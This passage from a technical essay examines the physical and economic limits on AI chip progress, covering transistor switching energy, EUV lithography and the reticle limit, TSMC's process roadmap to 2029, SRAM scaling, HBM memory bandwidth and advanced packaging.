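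The 60 millivolts are a physical limit at room temperature for any switch that works by raising and lowering an energy barrier to electrons. Cooling a chip with liquid nitrogen would cut the figure to about 15 millivolts, but refrigeration also takes power. Transistors that switch by tunnelling could in principle need less than 60 millivolts at room temperature, though nobody makes them in volume.

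As copper wires shrink, their resistance rises by more than their smaller cross-section alone would cause. An electron in copper travels about 40 nanometres between collisions, and in a narrower wire it also hits the sides, which adds resistance. Copper also needs a thin liner to stop it from spreading into the insulation, and the liner hardly shrinks. With a 2-nanometre liner on the sides and bottom, a square wire 20 nanometres across is 72% copper, and one 12 nanometres across is 56%. The thinner wire therefore has 3.6 times the resistance per unit of length, compared with 2.8 times if both wires were solid copper. The extra collisions raise it further. Manufacturers can't eliminate the collisions, but they can use metals that need no liner, or add layers of thicker wires, if customers will pay.

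Light arrives in separate photons, so the amount that reaches each feature on a chip varies randomly. At a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, about 20 photons of extreme ultraviolet light land on each square nanometre. If the light-sensitive coating absorbs a fifth of them, a square hole 20 nanometres wide absorbs about 1,600 photons and one 10 nanometres wide about 400. Random counts typically vary by their square root, so the variation is 2.5% for the larger hole and 5% for the smaller one. A chip has billions of these smaller holes, and a few of them will get 30% too little light and may fail to open. Four times the dose would bring the variation back down to 2.5%, but the machine would then print fewer wafers an hour, which would raise the cost of each wafer.

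Heat is also mostly an engineering cost. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, which leaves through the chip's surface. Liquid cooling removes more heat than air, so designers can keep raising each chip's power for a while, at growing expense. But hotter transistors leak more current, which produces more heat, and stacking silicon puts some transistors farther from the cooling.

### How far switching is from the Landauer limit

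A more fundamental limit applies to any computer that throws information away. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least

E = k_B × T × ln 2

of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is about 2.9×10^-21 joules. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) collects estimates of what present chips use. In the table, DRAM is the kind of memory that makes up HBM.

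| Operation | Energy in joules | Multiple of the limit for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| Switching a logic gate | 10^-16 to 10^-13 | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One 16-bit FLOP | 1.5×10^-13 | 50 million |
| Moving one bit across a chip | 6×10^-13 | 200 million |
| Reading one bit from DRAM | 5×10^-12 | 1.7 billion |

Comparing the energy of a FLOP with the minimum needed to erase one bit exaggerates the gap, because each FLOP erases many bits. Chips are still very far from the limit, and furthest in moving data. Reading a 16-bit number from DRAM takes as much energy as about 500 operations on it, and smaller transistors do little to shorten the distance the data travels.

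*Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) estimated that an Intel server processor was only about three orders of magnitude from the limit, under the extremely pessimistic assumption that every transistor discards a bit in every cycle. If efficiency kept doubling every 1.57 years, as it had from 1946 to 2009, that gap would close in less than 18 years. The real gap was wider because most transistors don't switch in most cycles, and efficiency has since improved more slowly.

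A reliable switch needs much more energy than the Landauer minimum, though. Suppose that heat flips a switch by mistake with probability exp(−E / k_B T). A chip with 10^11 transistors running at 1 gigahertz for three years has about 10^28 opportunities for such an error. Keeping the expected number of errors below one requires E to be about 65 k_B T, or some 90 times the Landauer limit. The most efficient gates in the table use nearly 400 times that energy. At the 29 to 40% annual improvement that Epoch AI found for whole chips, they would take roughly 18 to 23 years to reach 65 k_B T.

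*Beating the Landauer's limit by trading energy with uncertainty* (2011) proposes saving energy by accepting some uncertainty in a switch's result. Reversible computing is a more radical approach, in which a circuit never discards information and so can recover its inputs from its outputs. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* describes it as the only way around Landauer's limit, with no known fundamental minimum on its energy use. Commercial AI chips use neither approach. The wires and voltages of ordinary transistors limit the industry long before Landauer's principle does.

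### Extreme ultraviolet light and the reticle limit

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, against 193 for the machines it replaced on the finest layers. The smallest lines a machine can print in one exposure have a width of about

k × wavelength / numerical aperture,

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k depends on the process. Standard EUV machines have an aperture of 0.33, and with k at about 0.32 they print 13-nanometre lines. The newer "High-NA" machines have an aperture of 0.55 and print 8-nanometre lines. No process can push k below 0.25 in a single exposure.

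Manufacturers can still make finer patterns by exposing a layer several times with different masks. Each extra step adds cost and chances for error, but this method has let TSMC put off buying High-NA machines for production. In Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026), Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president at TSMC, attributed the delay to the gains his engineers kept finding with existing machines and the very high price of the new ones.

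The wider aperture also reduces the image's contrast. Nearly everything absorbs EUV light, so the mask has to be a mirror with a raised pattern on it. Van Schoot, van Setten and colleagues (2017) explain in *High-numerical aperture extreme ultraviolet scanner for 8-nm lithography and beyond* that a larger aperture makes light strike this mirror at steeper angles, so the pattern casts longer shadows and the mirror reflects unevenly. Their only remedy was for the optics to shrink the mask's image eightfold instead of fourfold, which narrows the angles at the mask.

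The mask is a standard six-inch square. Its patterned area measures 104 by 132 millimetres, so a fourfold reduction gives the normal field of 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. This is the reticle limit. An eightfold reduction in both directions would have cut the field to a quarter of that area and throughput to fewer than 100 wafers an hour. But the light slants towards the mask in only one direction, to keep the incoming and reflected beams apart, so the designers reduced the image eightfold in that direction and fourfold in the other. This halved the field to 26 by 16.5 millimetres. According to *Improving the resolution of extreme-UV lithography scanners*, this shape lets the machine scan faster and process more than 150 wafers an hour.

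Half a field is large enough for a phone processor but too small for Nvidia's largest AI dies, which are over 800 square millimetres. Designers can instead build a processor from several smaller chips, or the manufacturer can stitch two exposures together. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC, Samsung, and Intel shore up support with ASML*, stitching lowers a machine's output from up to 175 wafers an hour to around 125. Designers also have to follow extra rules near the seam, where a tiny misalignment can ruin a wire.

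ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines, wants to remove the seam by doubling the mask's length. ASML (2026) announced in September that it and TSMC aim for a pilot line for the larger masks by 2031 and production-ready systems by 2033. These masks would restore the full field and raise output, but they wouldn't make the printed features smaller.

TSMC intends to use High-NA in volume from 2030, at first with the small masks. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that in July Intel became the first company to ship high-volume logic chips with some High-NA layers. The chips are laptop processors, and Intel has also qualified those layers for its older EUV machines, so they show that the new machine works in a factory but not that it makes chips denser. TechRadar's *Intel says it has already passed a million High-NA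 EUV wafers* reports that by September four customers were running ten High-NA systems, which cost up to $350 million each.

Asterisk quoted a prediction by Paolo Gargini, who chaired the industry's roadmap organization, that photolithography would reach its limits around 2029. The companies now planning production past that date are spending heavily on the assumption that he was wrong, though they could fail.

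### New transistors and a new place for power wires

For more than a decade, leading chips used FinFETs, in which the channel is an upright fin with the gate on three sides. In a gate-all-around transistor, the channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate wraps around each one. This gives the gate better control of the channel, so the transistor leaks less current. Designers can also choose the width of the sheets, whereas with FinFETs they could only add or remove whole fins.

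TSMC's first gate-all-around process, N2, entered volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025. *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*, a post by Nenni on the industry forum SemiWiki, reports that N2 is expected to use 25 to 30% less power or run 10 to 15% faster than N3E, an improved 3-nanometre-class process, and to fit 15% more transistors in the same area. A commenter on the post doubted that the gate's better control of the channel will let manufacturers shorten gates much further. If so, the move from fin-shaped to sheet-shaped channels will bring only a one-time gain.

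Backside power delivery moves a chip's power wires to the back of the silicon. In an ordinary chip, they share the layers above the transistors with the signal wires. Moving them frees space at the front and lets the power wires be thicker and shorter, which lowers their resistance. A processor that uses 1,000 watts at 0.75 volts draws more than 1,300 amperes. Keeping the voltage loss to at most 5% requires the whole delivery path to have a resistance below about 28 millionths of an ohm. A smaller loss lets the designer lower the supply voltage, and energy use falls with the square of that voltage.

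Intel's 18A process already has backside power. TSMC will introduce it with A16, which the company now lists for 2027. Zhang said A16 would be ready in 2026 but customers would start volume production in 2027. Backside power suits AI processors best, because processing the back of the wafer adds cost and makes heat harder to remove. TSMC's chairman C.C. Wei said in October that some AI accelerators may use it and that phones such as the iPhone don't, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積魏哲家：A14客戶參與比2奈米更活躍 將成為比現有N2技術更大的製程節點*.

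Chips need two complementary kinds of transistor, which normally sit side by side. A complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) stacks one on top of the other, which Asterisk says could double density, although the wires to the lower transistor take up some of the saved area. CFETs are still in development. TSMC's roadmap has only gate-all-around transistors through 2029, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030* expects CFETs later. Asterisk also repeated an Intel claim that new materials might improve density tenfold by 2030. By TSMC's figures, the steps from N3 to N2, A14 and A13 increase density by less than 50% in total.

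### TSMC's roadmap to 2029

The table combines the plans TSMC (2026) presented in April with figures from Tom's Hardware's account of the same event. N2P is a slightly faster version of N2, and N2U is a later refinement of it.

| Process | Compared with | Density | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A16 | N2P | 1.07 to 1.10 times | +8 to 10% | −15 to 20% | 2027 |
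| N2U | N2P | 1.02 to 1.03 times (logic only) | +3 to 4% | −8 to 10% | 2028 |
| A14 | N2 | 1.2 times | +10 to 15% | −25 to 30% | 2028 |
| A13 | A14 | 1.06 times | – | – | 2029 |
| A12 | A16 | higher, no figure | higher, no figure | lower, no figure | 2029 |

The density figures for A16 and A14 are for a mixed chip with 50% logic, 30% SRAM (the memory inside a processor) and 20% analog circuits. For logic alone, A14's figure is 1.23. A13 is A14 with every length shrunk by about 3%, which reduces the area by 6%.

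An increase of 1.2 times over three years is about 6% a year. Doubling every two years means 41% a year, or 2.8 times the density over the same three years. At 6%, doubling takes over 11 years. A reader of Tom's Hardware made a similar point by comparing A14 with the step from 45 to 32 nanometres, which he put at 2.1 times. Another replied that manufacturers now release new processes more often, with smaller gains in between. New process names do appear more often, but the yearly rate already accounts for the shorter gaps. Including A13 brings density to about 1.27 times N2's after four years, which is still 6% a year.

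Power improves faster. A 25 to 30% cut in power lets the same electricity support 1.33 to 1.43 times as much switching, or 10 to 13% more each year. This often matters more than area to an AI company, because a data centre's electricity supply is fixed but there is usually room for more chips.

If a designer moves a 1,000-watt processor from N2 to A14 and fills the same area with 1.2 times as many transistors at the same speed, the processor draws 840 to 900 watts. Heat per unit of area, an old problem, falls even though voltage scaling ended long ago. The designer can use the difference to run a faster clock.

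But the saving applies only to the logic. If half of a system's power goes to memory, links and cooling, cutting logic power by 25 to 30% reduces the total by 12.5 to 15%. The system can then do only 1.14 to 1.18 times as much work with the same electricity.

TSMC gave newer figures at a European workshop late in 2026. Hardwareluxx's *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund* reports that A14 uses 23% less power than N2P and, on one slide, is 25% denser. This power saving is smaller than the one over N2 because N2P is itself better than N2. The workshop also produced a claim of 50% better energy efficiency, although using 23% less power gives only 30% more work per joule. *TSMC подготовила 1,4-нм техпроцесс A14 к проектированию чипов* (2026) explains that the two figures compare different designs. The 50% is for an A14 design that mixes fast and low-power circuits, measured against a basic N2P design,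 while the 23% is for A14 and N2P designs that both use such mixing.

For high-performance logic, TSMC expects energy efficiency to rise 2.3-fold from N3P, a 3-nanometre-class process from 2024, to A12 in 2029. That is about 18% a year, well above the gain in density. This gain includes better circuit design as well as better transistors. AI chips have been improving faster, at 29 to 40% a year, so to keep up that pace designers would have to find other improvements, such as shorter number formats.

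The dates look fairly safe. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* reports that in July an A14 test chip reached close to 90% of its target performance, and close to 90% of its 256-megabit memory arrays worked. In April 2023, about as long before N2 went into production, just over 50% of N2's arrays worked in the same test. High memory yield doesn't guarantee high processor yield, because processors are larger and less regular. The effort behind each generation also keeps growing. Wei said in TechNews' *魏哲家曝先進製程進度！A14 於 2028 年量產，A13 與 A12 接棒 2029 年登場* (2026) that developing a process such as A14, building the factories and reaching large volumes now takes five to seven years.

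AI chips may also get these transistors late. Nvidia's Rubin uses a 3-nanometre-class process, although N2 was in production before Rubin shipped.

### The stall in on-chip memory

SRAM, which makes up a processor's caches, normally uses six transistors for each bit. These transistors are already about the smallest on the chip, and they have to match closely, or the cell can lose its bit at low voltage. Random variation between transistors therefore hurts SRAM more than logic.

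The smallest memory cell measured 0.021 square micrometres on TSMC's N5, the 5-nanometre process of 2020, and was the same size on N3E three years later. Memory density still rose by 6% because engineers made the circuits around the cells more compact. For N2, TSMC's abstract for the 2024 IEDM conference gives a density of about 38 megabits per square millimetre, which Hardwareluxx puts at 11% above N3E.

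Nenni's post says N2's cell shrank to about 0.0175 square micrometres. Participants in the discussion noticed that the abstract gives no cell size and wondered whether someone had calculated it from the density. Their suspicion is reasonable, and the density is the safer figure. Cells of that size would raise density by 20%, not 11%, unless the surrounding circuits had grown. Cells of the old size could also reach 38 megabits per square millimetre, since they would fill only about 80% of the area.

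A14 should bring a larger gain in SRAM density of 28%, to roughly 48 megabits per square millimetre. Together, the three steps would raise density to 1.5 times that of N5 over eight years, or about 5% a year. SRAM is still getting denser, but even with A14 it will have improved more slowly than logic over the whole period.

AI processors therefore can't eliminate their need for external memory by using larger caches. A chip at the reticle limit filled entirely with SRAM would hold about 4 gigabytes on N2 and about 5 on A14, while a B200 has 180 gigabytes of HBM. TSMC plans to offer stacked SRAM with A14 from 2029, which would add capacity without taking area from the logic, but each extra layer adds the cost of another piece of silicon.

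### What a transistor costs

Asterisk dates the end of falling transistor costs to 2011, using figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies. In those figures, the cost per transistor was lowest at the 28-nanometre node. By the 3-nanometre node, a fixed number of transistors cost $2.16, about as much as in 2005. The figures are estimates, since foundries don't publish what a transistor costs them and the prices they charge include profit.

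Intel disputed the general claim in 2017, saying that its own cost per transistor was still falling at 14 and 10 nanometres because density was rising faster than the cost of a wafer. Intel then struggled for years to make its 10-nanometre process work, which weakens the example. I found no recent data that settles the dispute. For A14, with 1.2 times the density and the same share of working chips, a transistor gets cheaper only if the wafer costs less than 20% more. If the wafer costs 30% more, each transistor costs 8% more.

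Transistors that cost more can still be worth buying. As an invented example, suppose a new process adds $10,000 to the price of a wafer that yields 40 good AI chips, or $250 per chip. If each chip's logic draws 750 watts instead of 1,000, running it continuously for five years saves about 11,000 kilowatt-hours, worth nearly $900 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A phone would save almost nothing because it is idle most of the day. This may be why Tom's Hardware describes cost as less important for TSMC's AI processes. Wei says customers are engaging more actively with A14 than they did with N2. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, those customers must think the gains are worth the price.

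### Has density slowed for good?

The slowdown in density is hard to dispute through 2029, because TSMC's own plans show it and a company has no motive to understate its products. It is less clear whether the slowdown is permanent. Pessimists can point out that density grows by only about 6% a year over this period, despite the introduction of both gate-all-around transistors and backside power. CFETs might double density, but only once for each layer added, and each added layer means more heat to remove.

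Others would argue that density is the wrong measure, because buyers of AI chips want operations per watt and per dollar, and can get more silicon by putting several chips in a package. This argument is persuasive for a company short of electricity. It is weaker for caches, where density determines how much data stays close to the arithmetic circuits. Extra silicon also adds cost if transistors no longer get cheaper.

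The first test of whether the slowdown is permanent will come when independent laboratories can measure finished A14 chips, probably in late 2028 or 2029. A density gain of 1.2 times would only confirm TSMC's plan. The next full process, likely TSMC's first to use High-NA, will be a better test. Another gain of only 1.2 times over three years, despite High-NA's finer printing, would be strong evidence that the slowdown is permanent. A gain of 1.5 times or more over the same period, which is at least 14% a year, would suggest that the slowdown of the 2020s was temporary.

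Energy savings from smaller transistors can be measured in joules per operation at a fixed precision, across AI chips that differ mainly in their process. If A14 logic cuts energy use by 25 to 30% in working products, and A12 comes close to the promised 2.3-fold gain, people who prefer this measure can fairly say that transistors still deliver. If the savings shrink to 10 or 15% while the density gain stays at 1.2 times, progress will be weak by both measures.

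## Memory bandwidth and chip packaging

From 2017 to 2026, the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's leading GPU rose 32-fold and its memory bandwidth 21-fold. Bandwidth rose this much because designers doubled the number of memory stacks in a package, doubled the number of wires to each stack and ran each wire about five times as fast. Manufacturers can still make packages larger and stack dies, but each of these steps has a limit.

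### Arithmetic and bandwidth since 2017

Arithmetic circuits fill a chip's area, so arithmetic throughput rises with denser transistors, larger chips and shorter number formats. Data from memory has to enter through the chip's edge, over connections that shrink much more slowly than transistors. Shorter formats widen the gap between arithmetic throughput and memory bandwidth, because halving the number of bits lets the same wires carry twice as many numbers but fits about four times as many multipliers in the same area.

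The table uses speeds without sparsity. The V100's figures come from Nvidia (2019) and the A100's from Nvidia's *A100 datasheet*. The rest come from Nvidia's pages for the H100, GB200, GB300 and Vera Rubin. The ratios count FLOP, so they are twice what they would be in MAC.

| GPU | 16-bit FLOP/s | Memory bandwidth | Memory capacity | FLOP per byte at 16 bits | FLOP per byte at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
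| V100 (2017) | 1.25×10^14 | 0.9 TB/s | 16 or 32 GB | 139 | – |
| A100 (2020) | 3.1×10^14 | 2.0 TB/s | 80 GB | 153 | – |
| H100 (2022) | 9.9×10^14 | 3.35 TB/s | 80 GB | 295 | 591 |
| GB200 (2024) | 2.5×10^15 | 8 TB/s | 186 GB | 313 | 625 |
| GB300 (2025) | 2.5×10^15 | 8 TB/s | 288 GB | 313 | 625 |
| Rubin (2026) | 4.0×10^15 | 19.2 TB/s | 288 GB | 208 | 911 |

For 16-bit arithmetic, the ratio of computing speed to memory bandwidth more than doubled from the V100 to Blackwell, then fell by a third with Rubin. For 8-bit arithmetic, the ratio rose by almost half with Rubin. Rubin's memory bandwidth is 2.4 times the GB200's, while its 16-bit arithmetic is 1.6 times as fast and its 8-bit arithmetic 3.5 times as fast. Developers who have moved from 16-bit to shorter formats therefore face a wider gap between computing speed and bandwidth.

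Nvidia's advertised speed for Rubin, 5×10^16 FLOP/s at 4 bits, relies on sparsity. Without sparsity, Rubin reaches 3.5×10^16 FLOP/s, which is 3.9 times the B200's speed rather than 5.6 times.

Memory capacity has grown more slowly than either computing speed or bandwidth. In *FengHuang*, a Microsoft Research design for AI memory systems, Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) put the rise in computing speed per gigabyte of memory from the V100 to the GB200 at about 34-fold. With both chips at 16-bit precision, Nvidia's figures give only a 3.4-fold rise for the V100 version with more memory, so most of the 34-fold rise probably comes from comparing different precisions.

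### Generating one token

To generate each token, a chip must read all of a language model's active weights from memory. A dense model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. An H100 needs 21 milliseconds to read that much, so a single user gets at most 48 tokens per second. Rubin needs 3.6 milliseconds, which raises the limit to 274 tokens per second. Rubin's 8-bit arithmetic is nearly nine times as fast as the H100's, but the limit rises only 5.7-fold, in line with memory bandwidth, because the arithmetic for each token takes Rubin only 8 microseconds.

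When an H100 serves users in a batch, it needs roughly 300 of them for arithmetic to take as long as reading the weights from memory. Rubin needs about 456. That is half the FLOP it can perform per byte it reads, because each 8-bit weight takes up one byte and needs two FLOP per user.

Key-value caches can prevent an operator from reaching those numbers. In a model built like Llama 3 70B, a conversation of 10,000 tokens needs about 1.6 gigabytes of cache at 8 bits. After loading the weights, Rubin has room for about 130 such conversations. Generating one token for each requires reading the whole memory, which takes 15 milliseconds. The tensor cores are busy for less than a tenth of that time. Shorter conversations or smaller caches help, but in this example the memory fills up long before arithmetic limits the speed.

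Mixture-of-experts models require even larger batches. Li and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3 leaves up to 95% of its parameters inactive for any one token. A chip serving one user therefore reads only a twentieth of the weights for each token. But if 20 users' tokens go to experts at random, the chip must read about 64% of the weights. In a very large batch, each expert handles only a twentieth of the tokens, so it takes about 20 times as many users as in a dense model for the arithmetic to take as long as reading the weights. On Rubin, that is about 9,000 users, which is one reason operators spread such models over many GPUs.

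Reading a user's prompt moves fewer bytes per FLOP than generating text, because all the prompt's tokens are available at once and the chip can process them together. For Qwen3, a mixture-of-experts model, Li and colleagues calculate that the difference is roughly 100-fold.

Large batches reduce the speed each user gets. In one set of measurements in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026), raising the speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second per user cut each GPU's total output from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200, so each token took about 30 times as much GPU time.

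### How high-bandwidth memory works

An HBM stack consists of several memory dies on top of a base die that controls them. Vertical copper connections called through-silicon vias link the dies. The stack sits beside the processor on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring than a circuit board. Signals between them travel only a few millimetres, so designers can use thousands of fairly slow wires, which take less energy per bit than a few very fast ones.

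Total bandwidth is the number of stacks times the wires per stack times the speed of each wire. In the table, "wires" means data wires only, and the speeds are calculated from each GPU's total bandwidth.

| GPU | Memory | Stacks | Wires per stack | Gigabits per second per wire | Capacity per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | HBM2 | 4 | 1,024 | 1.8 | 4 or 8 GB |
| A100 | HBM2e | 5 | 1,024 | 3.2 | 16 GB |
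| H100 | HBM3 | 5 | 1,024 | 5.2 | 16 GB |
| GB300 | HBM3e | 8 | 1,024 | 7.8 | 36 GB |
| Rubin | HBM4 | 8 | 2,048 | 9.4 | 36 GB |

The GB300 has eight memory stacks with a total of 8,192 wires, according to Wccftech. Each wire in Rubin is only 20% faster than in the GB300, so most of the increase in bandwidth came from doubling the number of wires.

TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026) reports that Nvidia raised its memory bandwidth target for the Rubin GPU from 13 terabytes per second in March 2025 to 22 in January 2026. In September, Nvidia lowered the published figure to 19.2 without explanation. Memory makers can exceed the HBM4 industry standard, but by less than Nvidia had hoped. The standard requires only 8 gigabits per second per wire, or about 2 terabytes per second per stack. According to ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала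 характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink*, Nvidia had planned for about 10.75 gigabits per second per wire and settled for 9.375.

HBM4 may also have been in short supply. World Journal's *後黃仁勳時代 Nvidia VR傳延後放量* reported industry rumours that a shortage would push large shipments of Rubin into 2027. But *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026) reports that by December Nvidia said it was shipping over 1,000 racks a month. Each rack holds 576 HBM4 stacks, so if Nvidia's count is right, any shortage is not severe.

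Heat limits HBM. At the 5×10^-12 joules per bit given earlier for reading DRAM, moving 19.2 terabytes per second takes about 770 watts. HBM probably uses less energy per bit, but even at 3×10^-12 joules per bit, the same transfer rate would take about 460 watts. Heat from the lower dies has to escape through those above, and memory cells lose their charge faster when hot, so the stack must refresh them more often.

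Each through-silicon via takes up space on every die it passes through, and doubling the number of data wires requires more vias. Stacking more dies also requires thinner dies. If a stack can be at most about 775 micrometres high, 12 memory dies and a base die get an average of 60 micrometres each, including the material that joins them. With 16 memory dies, the average falls to 46 micrometres.

The memory cells themselves improve slowly. Each has one transistor and a capacitor that stores a charge. To read a cell, the chip connects the capacitor to a much longer wire and measures the small change in the wire's voltage. For example, if the wire has four times the cell's capacitance and starts half a volt away from it, its voltage changes by a tenth of a volt. A smaller capacitance would make the change even harder to detect, so as manufacturers make capacitors narrower, they have to make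 them taller to maintain the charge. A memory die held 8 gigabits in the larger V100 and holds 24 in Rubin, a threefold gain in nine years, or 13% a year.

### Memory latency

Adding memory stacks and wires increases bandwidth but doesn't reduce latency, the time it takes for the first byte to arrive. The chip still has to find the right row of cells, wait for the small voltage changes and send the data through its caches. SemiAnalysis says bandwidth has risen two- to threefold with each GPU generation while memory latency "has not improved at all".

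A chip can hide latency by requesting more data in advance. To keep the memory fully busy, the amount of data requested but not yet delivered must equal bandwidth times latency. At a latency of half a microsecond, that is about 1.7 megabytes for an H100 and 9.6 megabytes for Rubin. A large batch easily provides enough work to generate these requests, but a single user provides less because each small step of the calculation has to finish before the next one can start.

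SemiAnalysis uses GLM-5, a model with 744 billion parameters, as an example. At 4-bit precision, generating each token requires reading about 21 gigabytes of weights. A server with eight B200s has 64 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, enough to generate about 3,000 tokens per second for one user. The fastest conventional result on GPUs was 256 tokens per second.

Much of this shortfall comes from software. Conventional programs launch thousands of kernels one after another, and each kernel takes time to start and writes its intermediate results to HBM. The TileRT system compiles the whole model into one program that keeps running. With 8-bit weights, it reached 494 tokens per second on eight B200s, compared with 136 for the best conventional 8-bit software. That is only about a third of the bandwidth limit, and TileRT can serve only one request at a time.

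### The shoreline

A square processor 20 millimetres on a side has 400 square millimetres for arithmetic and 80 millimetres of edge for off-chip connections. If the side doubles to 40 millimetres and the circuits stay the same, the processor can do four times the arithmetic but has only twice the bandwidth. The ratio of area to edge is s/4 for a side of length s, so doubling the side doubles the arithmetic intensity a task needs to keep the chip busy. Denser transistors have a similar effect because they add arithmetic without adding edge.

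Engineers place most of a chip's circuits for outside connections along its edge, which they call the shoreline. They do this because many of the connections on the chip's underside carry power, and because a signal from the middle would have to cross the chip to reach a memory stack beside it.

Blackwell and Rubin each join two dies of nearly the maximum size. Two full-size dies joined along their 33-millimetre sides form a rectangle of 52 by 33 millimetres, with 170 millimetres of edge, compared with 236 for two separate dies. A memory stack takes up about 12 millimetres of edge, so four fit along each long side, for a total of eight, as in Blackwell and Rubin. The two short sides leave 66 millimetres for NVLink, the scale-out network and the connection to the server's main processor.

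A designer who wants more network bandwidth in this layout has to make the network circuits denser or give up memory. Removing one of Rubin's stacks would free about 12 millimetres but cut memory bandwidth by an eighth, or 2.4 terabytes per second.

Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* lists 432 gigabytes of memory and 23.3 terabytes per second of bandwidth for AMD's MI455X. That capacity corresponds to 12 stacks the size of Rubin's, in which case each wire runs at only 7.6 gigabits per second. By making room for 50% more stacks than Rubin, AMD would get 21% more bandwidth from slower wires.

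Li and colleagues propose moving most of the memory out of the GPU's package and into a shared pool of cheaper chips. In their simulations, four GPUs with such a pool matched or beat eight H200s in an ordinary server. The design would let operators add memory capacity without buying more computing power. But it needs links to the pool that are about as fast as HBM, and those links also take up space along the chip's edge. Nobody has yet shown that real hardware would achieve the simulated savings.

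### Packages larger than the reticle limit

The reticle limit applies to each die, so a package can hold more silicon than a lithography machine can print at once. Blackwell joins two dies with a link of 10 terabytes per second. If each die reads half its data from the other's memory, the total traffic across the link is about 4 terabytes per second. This is well within the link's capacity, so software can treat the pair as a single GPU.

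Joining dies also wastes less silicon than making one larger die. If flaws occur at random, averaging one per ten square centimetres, about 42% of full-size dies would be flawless, compared with 18% of dies twice as large. Manufacturers can test dies before joining them, and they can still sell a flawed die with its faulty parts switched off.

The usual packaging method for AI chips is TSMC's CoWoS, which mounts processors and HBM on a shared interposer. Rajendiran (2026), in *The Shift to System-Level AI Drives Next-Generation Silicon*, reports that TSMC's second generation of CoWoS will have finer connections with less resistance. Packages are also getting larger. Rubin's two processor dies and eight memory stacks cover about 3.2 times the reticle limit, assuming full-size dies and 130 square millimetres per stack. Nvidia's March 2025 plan for Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, had four large dies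 and 1 terabyte of memory in 16 stacks, according to Wccftech. On the same assumptions, these would cover about 6.4 times the reticle limit. In April 2025, TSMC planned to make 9.5-reticle packages in volume in 2027.

Packages with large interposers are hard to make. A square interposer of 9.5 reticles measures about 90 millimetres on a side, and only five fit on a round 300-millimetre wafer, which leaves over 40% of the wafer unused. Silicon expands by about 2.6 millionths of its length per degree, while the base under the interposer expands by roughly 15 millionths. When a 90-millimetre package cools by 200 degrees after soldering, the base shrinks 0.2 millimetres more than the silicon, which is enough to bend the package or crack its joints. Doubling the length of a package quadruples how far it bows at the same curvature.

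Assembly losses multiply as well. If each part is attached successfully 99% of the time, 90% of packages with ten parts work, but only 82% of those with 20 do. A failure late in assembly can waste all the good dies and expensive memory in the package. Power also rises with the amount of silicon. If two dies together draw 1,800 watts, four draw 3,600, which requires 4,800 amperes at 0.75 volts.

A larger package doesn't by itself improve the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth. Four dies in a row can have four memory stacks each, the same number per die as Rubin, which doubles both arithmetic and bandwidth relative to Rubin. If designers arranged many dies in a square, those in the middle would have no room for memory beside them. Long rows avoid this, but data then has to cross several dies to get from one end to the other.

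### Stacking dies vertically

Connections across the whole face of a die avoid the shoreline limit. In hybrid bonding, manufacturers press two dies together so that their copper pads join without solder. With pads 9 micrometres apart, a square millimetre holds about 12,000 connections. An 800-square-millimetre die holds nearly 10 million, compared with the 16,384 data wires that Rubin's memory uses. If a tenth of the die's connections carried data at 1 gigabit per second each, they would provide about 120 terabytes per second, over six times Rubin's bandwidth.

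AMD already sells processors with extra SRAM bonded on in this way. World Journal reports that Nvidia's Feynman GPUs, planned for 2028, are expected to use hybrid bonding and HBM5, though that doesn't necessarily mean Nvidia will put main memory on top of the processor. TSMC plans to offer stacked SRAM with A14 in 2029.

Heat is the main obstacle to putting a full memory stack above a processor. A large GPU gives off roughly 1 watt per square millimetre. If that heat passes through 12 memory dies, each 50 micrometres thick, the silicon adds only about 5 degrees to the processor's temperature. But ordinary bonding layers, which are each 10 micrometres thick and conduct heat about a hundredth as well as silicon, would add around 120 degrees. The much thinner layers in hybrid bonding could reduce that to about 10 degrees. A designer could instead put the processor on top, next to the cooler,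 but then its power would have to come up through the memory.

*AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) calls for densely stacking memory and arithmetic circuits as part of a plan to make AI a thousand times as efficient within ten years. The group includes researchers from Nvidia, Google, AMD and the memory maker SK Hynix. Their target requires efficiency to double every year. Epoch AI measured gains of 29 to 40% a year for AI chips, which would compound to 13 to 29 times over ten years. The plan relies on better algorithms as well as stacking to reach its target.

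### How much growth packaging has left

Packaging can increase memory bandwidth only a limited number of times, though those increases could continue for years. The 21-fold rise in bandwidth since 2017 came from doubling the number of stacks, doubling the number of wires per stack, and making each wire 5.3 times as fast. Only the speed per wire has risen in every generation, by an average of 20% a year. If that were the only improvement, bandwidth would double in just under four years, whereas it has been doubling about every two.

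Packages can't grow at that pace for long either. A whole 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 82 reticles, roughly 26 times the silicon in Rubin. That is fewer than five doublings, so packages that doubled in area every two years would reach the size of a wafer in less than a decade. Vertical stacking could add more, particularly if memory can sit directly above or below the arithmetic circuits, but each added layer makes heat harder to remove.

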